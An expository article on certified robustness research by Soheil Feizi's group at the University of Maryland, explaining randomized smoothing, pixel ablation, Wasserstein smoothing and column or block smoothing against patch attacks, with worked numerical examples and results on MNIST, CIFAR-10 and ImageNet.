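# Certified robustness beyond small pixel noise: the work of Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland

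## What a robustness certificate promises and how one is built

Certified robustness is the study of proofs that an attacker cannot change a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph. Neural networks classify ordinary inputs well, but tampering too slight for a person to notice can change their answer. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Starting in 2019, Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and a few doctoral students built classifiers that come with proofs against tampering. Most earlier proofs covered faint noise added to the pixels of an image. The Maryland group went on to cover changes that move brightness from one part of an image to another, stickers, and training data that an attacker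 has corrupted.

### What the attacker may change

Adversarial examples are easy to make. A network learns by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments to its weights, each in the direction that lowers its error. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, an attacker runs much the same procedure on the input, adjusting the pixels until the network's answer changes.

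A classifier may resist small changes to its input but not larger ones, so every claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is the exact set of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make. Most threat models limit the size of the change, which is commonly measured in four ways. For example, in a grey image with brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker might brighten one pixel by 0.3 and darken another by 0.4.

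- L0 counts the changed pixels: 2.
- L1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.7.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²: 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

A cap on L0 lets the attacker change a few pixels by any amount, while a cap on L-infinity lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. L2 values are harder to picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, explain that a change of L2 size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. L0 values depend on how pixels are counted. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a color pixel once however many of its three color channels change. Some other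 researchers count each channel separately, so "one pixel" in their results is a third of a pixel by Levine and Feizi's count.

None of these measures accurately captures which changes a person would overlook. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, report that a classifier hardened against one such threat model remains fragile against others. Some attacks are also easy to see. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, changes its pixels drastically, but any driver can still read the sign. For this reason, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, study attacks that can change pixels arbitrarily within one small region.

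### Why defenses kept breaking

A defense that stops the attacks used to test it may still fail against others. Adversarial training is the most successful of the defenses judged by attacking them. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. This stopped attacks that take a single step along the gradient, so attackers began taking many steps. Defensive distillation stopped those attacks, until attackers broke it too. A tutorial by LAMSADE (2025), a computer science laboratory at Paris Dauphine University, attributes many such failures to gradient masking, in which the defense scrambles the gradients that an attacker would follow. This stops the attacks used in the test but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

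Defenses against patches have also failed against newer attacks. One published attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to 0% by placing a 42-by-42-pixel square on 299-by-299-pixel images, covering about 2% of the area. The best practical defense at the time seemed to withstand this, but Chiang and colleagues designed an attack against that defense and, as Levine and Feizi recount, reduced its accuracy to 14%.

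Testing a model against known attacks can show only that those attacks failed. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) distinguishes such tests from proofs by what it takes to refute each. One more adversarial example doesn't refute a measured accuracy of, say, 60% under attack, because that figure already allows for failures. A certified claim about an input is refuted by a single counterexample within the stated perturbation size.

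### Certificates and the numbers that summarize them

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no attack within the threat model up to a stated size changes the classifier's answer. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

Certification methods are either exact or conservative. An exact method either proves that no harmful change exists or finds one. This requires analyzing the whole network, and when Cohen and colleagues surveyed exact methods in 2019, none had scaled beyond networks of moderate size. A conservative method may fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. The Maryland group's certificates are conservative, so when an input is not certified, nothing has been proved about it.

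Each certificate applies to only one input, so papers summarize the certificates across a whole test set. Suppose a classifier has processed ten test images, and attack size is the number of pixels changed.

| Image | Answer without attack | Largest certified attack | Counts at size 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 12 | yes |
| 2 | right | 9 | yes |
| 3 | right | 8 | yes |
| 4 | right | 6 | yes |
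| 5 | right | 5 | yes |
| 6 | right | 3 | no |
| 7 | right | 1 | no |
| 8 | right | 0 | no |
| 9 | wrong | 7 | no |
| 10 | wrong | 0 | no |

Clean accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right when nobody attacks, is 80%. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share that it gets right and certifies at that size. It is 70% at one pixel, 60% at three, 50% at five and 40% at six. Image 9 never counts toward certified accuracy because the classifier's answer is wrong, even though that answer is provably stable up to seven pixels. Median certified robustness is the largest attack size at which certified accuracy is at least 50%, which here is five pixels. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same definition of certified accuracy for corrupted training data, with the number of poisoned samples as the attack size.

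The median has to include misclassified images. Dropping images 9 and 10 from the table would raise it from five pixels to six without any change in the classifier. The effect can be much larger on real data. For one ImageNet classifier, Levine and Feizi report a median of 16 pixels over all test images and 33 over the 61% it classified correctly.

### Randomized smoothing

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is hard. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by changing only how the network is used. It makes many randomly altered copies of an input, classifies each with an ordinary model called the base classifier, and returns the most common answer. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced this as a provable defense, and Cohen and colleagues then worked out the exact guarantee it gives when the alteration is Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel a random amount drawn from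 a bell curve of width σ.

The argument rests on overlap. Imagine the noisy copies of an image as a cloud of points around it. A slightly attacked image has its own cloud, displaced by the attack. If the noise is much larger than the attack, the clouds nearly coincide, and almost any noisy copy of one image could just as well have come from the other. The votes cannot then differ by much, whatever the base classifier is like inside. To turn this into a number, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst possible base classifier: among all those that give the top class a share p of the votes on the original image, which one loses the most when the cloud moves? It is one whose boundary between classes is flat and at right angles to the attack. For that classifier the top class keeps a majority as long as the L2 size of the attack stays below

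$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. No base classifier can do worse than the worst one, so the radius holds for all of them.

On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 size 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At size 3.0, the best setting gave a certified accuracy of 12% and a clean accuracy of 44%. Adding more noise allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy. The method also works better for some measures of size than for others. Kumar, in *PhD Defense*, shows that when the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, L-infinity certificates shrink as the number of pixels grows, and they guarantee very little for ordinary images.

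Overlap is easier to see when the alteration hides pixels rather than adding noise. This is ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced for L0 attacks. From an image of d pixels they keep k pixels chosen at random and replace the rest with a special marker for "no value". Now compare an image with an attacked version that differs in ρ pixels, and hide the same pixels in both. If the k surviving pixels include none of the ρ changed ones, the two altered copies are identical and the base classifier has to give the same answer to both. Votes can differ only where the selection hits a changed pixel, and the chance of that is

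$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}.$$

The attack can therefore change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the top class starts with more than 0.5 + Δ, it keeps its majority. Each image in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Keeping 45 of them when the attack changes 8 makes Δ about 0.378, so the top class needs more than 87.8% of the votes for this guarantee to hold.

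The marker for a hidden pixel must be distinguishable from any real color, since even black conveys information about a digit. Levine and Feizi encode a grey pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden one as (0, 0), which no real pixel can produce. A concurrent method by Lee and colleagues replaced pixels with random values, so the base classifier could not tell real pixels from replaced ones. Its median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation method.

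The top class's share of the votes has to be estimated, because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, too many to run the base classifier on them all. Levine and Feizi's experiments use 1,000 copies of the image to identify the leading class, then 10,000 new copies to measure its share, since reusing the first batch would tend to overstate it. Suppose the leading class receives 9,000 of the 10,000 votes. The true share might be a little below 90%, so a standard calculation for repeated yes-or-no trials gives a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with 95% confidence. Here the bound is about 89.5%, which is above the 87.8% needed for eight pixels, so the image is certified. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound would be only about 84%, and the same image would not be certified.

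Certification is slow. With 100,000 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture on the graphics card they used. The proof also applies to the true majority vote, but the classifier can only estimate that vote when it makes a prediction. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may push the vote so close to even that the classifier often abstains.

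### The common procedure

The ablation proof contains a recipe that recurs, with changes of detail, in much of the group's later work.

1. Name what the attacker can touch, and choose a unit for it: a pixel, a patch of a given size, a training example.
2. Alter or split the input so that each unit of attack reaches only a few of the votes.
3. Compare the lead of the top class with the votes at risk.

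Suppose there are 100 votes, 62 for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 8 for "fox". An attacker does the most damage with each vote by moving it from cat to dog, which cuts cat's lead of 32 by two. After 15 such moves, cat still wins by 47 to 45. After 16, the two are tied at 46, and the result depends on a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance. After 17, dog wins. The answer is therefore safe against any attack that reaches at most 15 votes. The number of units of attack this covers depends on how many votes each unit can reach. If each unit reaches one vote, the certificate covers 15 units. This is the case in deep partition aggregation, the group's defense against corrupted training data, where inserting or removing one example reaches one vote (Levine and Feizi, 2020, *Deep Partition Aggregation*). If each unit reaches five votes, the certificate covers three.

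These 100 votes come from every possible altered copy. When there are few enough copies to evaluate them all, the method is de-randomized, so the count is exact and needs no confidence bound. When they sample, Levine and Feizi, like Cohen and colleagues, check whether the top class keeps more than half of all votes, because bounding every rival's share at once adds estimation error. By that test, cat is safe only up to 11 lost votes. An exact count also allows a comparison with the actual runner-up, so the eight votes for fox no longer count as though they belonged to dog. Levine and Feizi's *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) extended exact counting to L1 attacks.

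The arithmetic doesn't depend on the base classifier's design, so a builder can swap in a better network without a new proof. The second step is the difficult one, because keeping an attack away from most votes means letting each vote rest on little information, and a base classifier that sees little makes mistakes. In Levine and Feizi's MNIST results, accuracy with 5 pixels visible was 32%, and the median image had no certificate. With 45 visible, accuracy was 96.7% and the median certificate reached its peak of 8 pixels. With 100 visible, accuracy rose to 98.8%, but each changed pixel now touched so many votes that the median certificate fell to 4. The loss of accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, where the more accurate setting with a median certificate of 7 pixels classified 78% of images correctly, against 93% for the same type of network without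 protection.

A certificate of 8 pixels is a lower bound, so the classifier may withstand larger changes. When Levine and Feizi attacked the 45-pixel classifier with a strong existing method, the median attack had to change 31 pixels to succeed. An ideal attacker would need to change somewhere between 8 and 31 pixels.

### Who did the work, and what the group does now

Feizi joined Maryland in 2018, according to AI Engineer's *Soheil Feizi*, a conference biography. Alexander Levine was the first author of the papers on ablation, patches and partitioned training data, which appeared between November 2019 and June 2020. Aounon Kumar extended certificates from single classifications to agents attacked at every step of a task and to models that output images. Wenxiao Wang worked on the later poisoning defenses. All three have left; Levine and Kumar graduated in 2023 and Wang in 2025, according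 to the University of Maryland's *The Lab & Beyond*. Levine moved to the University of Texas at Austin and, according to Levine's *Alexander Levine*, now works mainly on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward.

The group's focus has also shifted. In *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, Feizi puts reliable AI agents and dependable foundation models (large general-purpose models) at the center of the research, alongside RELAI.ai, a startup Feizi founded that works on continual learning for agents. "Provable and practical defenses" remain one of six themes. The ACL Anthology, an index of language-technology conferences, lists papers from 2025 and 2026 under *Soheil Feizi* on how agents choose tools, how language models reason and how well detectors recognize AI-polished writing. None of them certifies robustness against an attack. The closest is DyePack, by Cheng, Wang, Moayeri and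 Feizi, which plants marked examples in a public test set to catch models that trained on it. It has a proof, but of a limit on the rate of false accusations.

Certification is still an aim of a $1.8 million project on language models funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, Feizi describes the project's goal as "a certifiable safety net", and the team plans to use smoothing among other tools. Other researchers have built on the original proofs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses partitioned training data to certify generated text, and *SMSR* (2026) applies the ablation argument to the stored memories of AI agents when an attacker controls a limited number of the entries an agent may retrieve.

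## Certifying against brightness moved across an image

A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, although nearly every pixel has a new value. The L1, L2 and L-infinity measures compare images pixel by pixel and don't account for how far brightness has moved. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on MNIST digits. Shifting a digit by 5% of the image's width changed it by 5.2 in L2 on average, and shifting it by 20% changed it by only 10.3. The Wasserstein distances for the same two shifts were 1.0 and 4.2, roughly proportional to the length of the shift.

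### The cost of moving intensity

The 1-Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats brightness as material that someone has to carry. First divide every pixel's brightness by the image's total, so that the values add up to 1. Then find the cheapest way to rearrange the intensity of image x into that of image x′, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance moved:

$$W_1(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{a,b} \Pi_{ab}\, d(a,b).$$

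Π_ab is the amount of intensity moved from pixel a to pixel b, and d(a, b) is the distance between them, called the ground distance. The amounts leaving pixel a must add up to x_a, and those arriving at pixel b to x′_b. Moving 10% of the intensity by one pixel adds 0.1 to the sum of Π_ab · d(a, b), and so does moving 1% of it by ten pixels.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed this distance as a threat model because it naturally covers ordinary image manipulations such as scaling. Their attacker may rearrange an image's intensity in any way that costs no more than a fixed radius. (The same distance can compare whole populations of images, which is how *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses it, but this attacker changes one image at a time.)

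The definition compares only normalized images, so a dimmed copy is at distance 0 from the original. When Hu and colleagues divided the brightness of MNIST test images by 30, a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of them. Hu and colleagues therefore require the attacker to preserve the total brightness and keep every pixel within its valid range. Dimming doesn't affect a classifier that receives only normalized images, since the dimmed copy and the original become the same input.

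### Flows between neighboring pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, gave the first certificate for this threat model. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used Laplace noise to prove a certificate for L1 attacks. Levine and Feizi represented images so that the Wasserstein distance becomes an L1 distance, which let them reuse that proof.

Their description records how much intensity crosses each boundary between neighboring pixels, so a long move is treated as a series of one-pixel moves. Suppose an attacker changes a row of four pixels from intensities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The total intensity to the left of a boundary can change only by the amount that crosses it, so we can find each flow by comparing the running totals before and after the change.

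| Boundary between pixels | Total to its left, before | Total to its left, after | Flow across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to the right |
| 2 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 to the right |
| 3 and 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 to the left |

The sizes of the flows, ignoring direction, add up to 0.4, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two images. No rearrangement has a smaller total, because in one dimension only one set of net flows turns the first image into the second.

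Every image can be described by the flows that produce it from a fixed reference image, such as one with all its intensity in pixel 1. The original becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the attacked image becomes (0.8, 0.4, 0). These differ by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so their L1 distance is again 0.4. In these coordinates, a Wasserstein attack of size 0.4 is an L1 attack of size 0.4, so an L1 certificate covers it.

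In two-dimensional images, the flows are no longer unique. For example, sending 0.1 around a ring of four pixels leaves every pixel unchanged but adds 0.4 to the total flow. Levine and Feizi rely on a theorem by Ling and Okada, which implies that the smallest total flow between two images still equals their Wasserstein distance if the ground distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. The certificate still holds because, whichever flows describe the original image, some description of the attacked image differs from them by exactly the Wasserstein distance between the two images, and one such description is enough for the proof. Different descriptions of the same image also produce the same noisy copies, so they receive the same votes.

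Implementing the method doesn't require computing the reference flows, because adding noise to them has the same effect as moving random amounts of intensity between neighboring pixels of the image.

1. Normalize the image so that its intensities add up to 1.
2. For each boundary between neighboring pixels, draw a Laplace random number with standard deviation σ. Subtract it from the pixel on one side and add it to the pixel on the other. A 28-by-28 MNIST image has 1,512 such boundaries.
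3. Classify the result with a base classifier trained on images with the same kind of noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 copies and then 10,000 new ones, as in ablation, to get a 95% lower bound p on the leading class's share.
5. Convert p into a radius.

Some pixels in the noisy copies will be negative, but the base classifier can handle them, and the pixel values still sum to 1. For color images, step 2 treats each color channel separately because the attacker in this threat model cannot move intensity from one channel to another.

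### From votes to a radius

Laplace noise with standard deviation σ has a density proportional to exp(−√2|z|/σ). If an attack shifts the center by t, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(√2t/σ). The draws at different boundaries are independent, so these factors multiply. An attack with total flow ρ therefore changes the probability of any noisy copy by a factor of at most exp(√2ρ/σ).

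In the worst case the top class's share shrinks by that factor while a rival's share grows by it. As with ablation, Levine and Feizi count all the remaining votes as a single rival's. The top class then keeps its lead if

$$p \ge e^{2\sqrt{2}\,\rho/\sigma}\,(1-p), \quad\text{which gives}\quad \rho = \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This radius counts distance in horizontal and vertical steps, so a diagonal neighbor is two steps away. Wong and colleagues' attack uses straight-line (L2) ground distance, by which the same neighbor is √2 away. A route in steps is never more than √2 times as long as the straight line, so dividing by √2 gives a radius that is safe for their attack:

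$$R = \frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the odds p/(1 − p) are 199 to 1, their logarithm is 5.29, and R is 0.0132. No attacker can change the answer by moving 1.3% of the image's intensity by one pixel, or 0.13% of it by ten pixels.

Because of the logarithm, large radii require very high odds. Doubling this radius at the same noise level would take odds of about 39,600 to 1. The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the 95% bound on p is only 0.9997, which limits R to about 2.03σ. With 100,000 votes, all in agreement, the limit would be 2.60σ.

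### Results on digits and photographs

For comparison, Levine and Feizi also tried adding Laplace noise to each pixel independently. Moving intensity from one pixel to another lowers the first and raises the second by the same amount, so the L1 change is at most twice the Wasserstein distance. Half of an L1 radius is therefore a valid Wasserstein radius. The two methods gave these results on MNIST.

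| σ | Clean accuracy, flow noise | Median radius, flow noise | Clean accuracy, pixel noise | Median radius, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |

Flow noise certified a median radius of 0.0132 at its best setting, about twice pixel noise's best of 0.0062. At σ = 0.005, its median of 0.0101 was the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify. At least half of the digits must therefore have received a correct and unanimous vote, so the sample size limited the median. If those votes had stayed unanimous over 100,000 copies, the median would have been about 0.0130 with no loss of accuracy. When a median reaches this ceiling of 2.03σ, collecting more votes is a better first step than adding noise.

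The formulas alone give flow noise an advantage of only a factor of √2, but at σ = 0.01 the median was 2.5 times as large. The rest of the gain came from the base classifier, which recognized 95.0% of single noisy copies under flow noise and 89.3% under pixel noise. Levine and Feizi offer a plausible explanation. Suppose the network relies on the total intensity in a square patch of k by k pixels, perhaps to tell whether part of a digit's stroke passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to that total, so the variance is k²σ². Flow between two pixels inside the patch leaves the total unchanged, so only flow across the 4k boundaries around the edge matters, and the variance is 4kσ². For a patch 10 pixels wide, the variance is 40σ² under flow noise, compared with 100σ² under pixel noise.

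Pixel noise has the advantage for fine detail. The two variances are equal at k = 4, and flow noise has four times the variance of pixel noise for a single pixel. A classifier gains from flow noise only if it can rely on features more than four pixels wide, as it evidently can with handwritten digits.

Certificates for CIFAR-10 photographs were far smaller. The best median radius was 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002 and a clean accuracy of 77.6%. At a quarter of that noise, accuracy rose to 87.0% and the median radius fell to 0.000101, again the largest that 10,000 votes can certify at that noise level. The radius formula does not include the number of pixels, so image size matters only through how well the base classifier performs under noise. Levine and Feizi point out that an unprotected network is also much easier to attack on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

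They then ran Wong and colleagues' attack against the smoothed MNIST classifier. The attack takes 200 gradient steps, widening the allowed radius every ten steps, and stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer or abstains. The median radius at which it succeeded was about 100 times the median certified radius. For the ablation certificate on the same digits, the ratio was about four. A hundredfold gap can mean that the certified radii are far too small, that the attack is weak, or both.

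### How much of the gap was a weak attack

Two groups showed in 2020 that the attack was weak. After each gradient step, the attack must bring the altered image back within the allowed radius, and Wong and colleagues did this with a fast approximation. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested the approximation on random data for which the correct result lies at distance 0.5. Its results lay between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the setting, so the attack used only part of the allowed radius at each step. Using an exact method instead reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at radius 0.005 to 3.4%, compared with 65.6% under the best setting of the older attack. On MNIST at radius 0.2, accuracy fell to 13.3%, compared with 82.3% under the older attack.

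Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack by taking larger steps and using the size of each pixel's gradient as well as its sign. This reduced the average radius needed to fool an unprotected MNIST network from 0.443 to 0.135. At a radius of about 0.26, the network that Wong and colleagues had trained adversarially was 91% accurate on MNIST under the old attack and 8% accurate under the new one.

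Hu and colleagues also found that images produced by the old attack often used less than half of the permitted distance. Levine and Feizi had recorded the permitted distance, so their hundredfold figure probably overstates how far the successful attacks moved the intensity. Stronger attacks could instead exceed the permitted distance, because the old code finished by clipping every pixel to the valid range. For strong attacks the excess averaged 50%, and in some cases it was over 200%. Comparisons between a Wasserstein certificate and an attack should therefore use a distance recomputed from the final image.

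These results narrow the gap but do not close it. Wu and colleagues reduced an unprotected CIFAR-10 network to 30.3% accuracy at radius 0.001, only 4.5 times the best median certificate. A smoothed network should withstand larger attacks, but the main experiments in both papers do not show how much larger, because they attack unprotected and adversarially trained networks.

Training with the stronger attacks also produced more robust networks. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with Wu and colleagues' attack had 56.8% accuracy at radius 0.005, against 41.2% for one trained with the older attack. On MNIST at radius 0.5, the figures were 59.7% and 0.6%. These radii are more than 20 times the certified medians, but the networks' robustness at them is not proven.

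### Later certificates and a test on heart recordings

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, also used flows but did not add noise. Applying flows to an image only adds and subtracts intensities, so if R is the reference image and δ the list of flows, the resulting image is R + Aδ for a fixed matrix A. Many networks begin by multiplying the image by a weight matrix W and adding a bias b. Replacing W with WA and b with WR + b gives a network that takes flows as input and returns the same output as the original network does for the resulting image. Any method that verifies networks against L1 changes can then be run on the new network, and the radius it proves is a Wasserstein radius for the original.

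This approach certifies the unmodified network, so it loses no accuracy to added noise and has no statistical error from sampling votes. It also has the limits of the verification method it uses, and such methods have been difficult to apply to large networks.

Wegel and colleagues also identify a source of slack. Most combinations of flows would make some pixels negative, which is impossible in a real image, but an L1 certificate still has to cover them. They remove this slack by checking only flows that yield valid images. This takes more computation, but the resulting radius is exact if the verifier is exact. The proof behind Wasserstein smoothing also covers the impossible flows, so it is more conservative than necessary.

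The method should work best on one-dimensional data, where the flows are unique and the conversion to L1 is exact. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, tested it on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity as one value per time step. Their attack succeeded on up to 100% of the recordings in one dataset, 74% in another and 62% in a third. They then applied smoothing with σ = 0.1 to recordings on which the attack had succeeded. Smoothing restored some correct answers when the attack was small but helped little beyond a distance of about 0.06, even though the altered recordings still looked almost identical to the originals. The gain was very small at every distance for attacks that could change individual values by up to 0.2.

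The certified figures from Wang and colleagues need caution. With σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies per recording, they report that certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, then levels off beyond 0.1. By their formula, a radius of 0.1 requires odds of about two trillion to one in favor of the predicted class, which 100 copies cannot establish. Even if all 100 copies agreed, the 95% bound that Levine and Feizi apply would support a radius of only about 0.012. The plateau would be expected if Wang and colleagues put an observed share of 100% into the formula without a confidence bound.

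### Recognizing a radius that is too small to matter

A Wasserstein radius is easier to judge when compared with the intensity of a single pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three color values each, so an average color value is 1/3,072 of the total intensity, or 0.000326. The best median certificate, 0.000223, guarantees that the prediction won't change if an attacker moves about two thirds of one average color value to the neighboring pixel. Few users would accept the drop in clean accuracy, or 11,000 runs of the network per image, for that guarantee.

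The user should also measure the changes that the certificate is meant to cover. Shifting a whole image by one pixel moves all of its intensity by one pixel, a Wasserstein distance of 1, which is 76 times the median MNIST certificate. Hu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.5 for rotating an MNIST digit by five degrees and 0.3 for the slightest blur they tried, which are 38 and 23 times the median certificate. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the same rotation and blur produce distances more than a thousand times the median certificate. Wasserstein smoothing thus gives no guarantee against the everyday manipulations that made the distance attractive.

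Even much larger radii might not provide that protection. Hu and colleagues tested their own adversarially trained networks on shifted, rotated and blurred images and found a clear benefit only for blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, where accuracy under the slightest blur rose from 35.1% to 69.5%. On MNIST digits rotated by 20 degrees, the adversarially trained network classified 79.1% correctly and the ordinary one 91.9%. Training on rotated images would be a better defense against rotation, and Hu and colleagues consider this approach effective when the expected change is known in advance.

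A certificate's value against a deliberate attacker depends on how it compares with the radius at which the best known attack defeats an unprotected network. On MNIST that radius averages 0.135, ten times the median certificate, so for a typical digit the certificate rules out attacks that would probably have failed anyway. On CIFAR-10, attacks at a radius of 0.001 change most of an unprotected network's answers. A certificate of that size would be useful, but the median certificate from Wasserstein smoothing is less than a quarter as large.

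## Certifying against a patch on an image

Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation defends against attacks that change a few pixels anywhere in an image. They adapted it to certify against patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign, by changing only which pixels the base classifier receives. The original certificate was almost useless against patches, but the adapted one nearly doubled the best earlier certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs.

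### From scattered pixels to a patch

Randomized ablation shows the base classifier a random selection of pixels and hides the rest. The top class is safe if it has more than 0.5 + Δ of the votes, where Δ is the chance that the selection includes at least one changed pixel.

Levine and Feizi got their best ImageNet result by showing the classifier 1,000 of an image's 50,176 pixels, about 2%. For an attack on 16 pixels, Δ is then 0.275, so the top class needs more than 77.5% of the votes. The correct class received that share in at least half of the 400 test images, so the median certificate is 16 pixels. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Lee, Yuan and colleagues had reached a median of one color channel of one pixel.

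Levine and Feizi calculated how much information Lee and colleagues lost by replacing pixels with random values instead of hiding them. Either method can keep about 10% of the original color values and certify against one changed value with 59.6% of the votes. If the values in the image are uniformly random, an ablated copy, which hides the rest, then carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 for a copy with random replacements. Others have since tightened the ablation certificate. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with a more exact analysis of the same votes, and Hammoudeh and Lowd with a better way of combining them.

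An m-by-m pixel patch is an attack on m² pixels, so the ablation certificate covers it in principle, but in practice it certifies very little. A 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image changes 25 of 1,024 pixels. With 50 pixels visible, Δ is 0.72, and the top class would need more than 122% of the votes. With 25 visible, Δ falls to 0.465 and the class needs 96.5%. Levine and Feizi found that 13.3% of images met this standard, at a clean accuracy of 68.3%. On ImageNet, certification is practically impossible because 1,000 random pixels miss a 32-by-32 patch only about once in a billion tries.

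The ablation certificate allows for 25 changed pixels scattered across the image, but a patch attacker can only change pixels that lie together. Visible pixels are much more likely to miss a patch if they also lie together. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with a 3-by-3 patch on an 8-by-8 image. Four pixels chosen independently include part of the patch 46% of the time. If the four pixels form a 2-by-2 block, the block overlaps the patch in 16 of its 64 possible positions, or 25%. Even a full one-pixel-wide column of eight pixels overlaps the patch in only three of eight positions, or 37.5%.

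Neighboring pixels are also easier for a classifier to interpret than scattered ones. For a 5-by-5 patch on an MNIST digit, five random pixels include part of the patch 15% of the time, and a classifier that uses five pixels at a time gets 32% of digits right. A column two pixels wide overlaps the patch 21% of the time but contains 56 pixels, and clean accuracy rises to 97%.

### Block and column smoothing

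In column smoothing, the base classifier receives copies of the image that each show only one vertical strip, s pixels wide. There is one copy for each column where the strip can start. Strips wrap around from the right edge to the left, so an image w pixels wide has w copies.

Suppose the patch covers columns i to i + m − 1. A strip that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1, so it overlaps the patch when x is between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, inclusive. The patch therefore overlaps m + s − 1 strips, wherever the attacker puts it. Block smoothing uses s-by-s blocks instead of strips. A block has to overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically, so the patch touches (m + s − 1)² of the possible blocks.

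Only strips that touch the patch can change their votes, and each vote that moves from the top class to a rival reduces the lead by two. The answer c is therefore safe if, for every other class c′,

$$n_c \ge n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c > c'] + 2(m+s-1),$$

where n_c is the number of votes for class c. For blocks, the last term is 2(m + s − 1)². The middle term accounts for ties. The classes are numbered, and the classifier returns the lower-numbered class when two are level. The term is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one.

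Levine and Feizi's best setting for certifying CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, against a 5-by-5 patch used strips four pixels wide.

1. Make 32 copies of the image, each with a different strip visible.
2. Run the base classifier on every copy and count the votes.
3. Return the class with the most votes, or the lower-numbered class in a tie.
4. Compare the lead with the votes at risk. The patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, so a lead of 16 is enough over a higher-numbered rival, and a lead of 17 over a lower-numbered one.

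In CIFAR-10, "cat" is class 3 and "dog" is class 5, and the classifier breaks ties in favor of the lower class number. Suppose cat gets 23 votes, dog 7 and frog 2. The worst possible patch moves eight votes from cat to dog, which ties them at 15, and the classifier still answers cat. If dog had 23 votes and cat 7, moving eight votes from dog to cat would produce the same tie and change the answer to cat, so a lead of 16 is not enough to certify dog.

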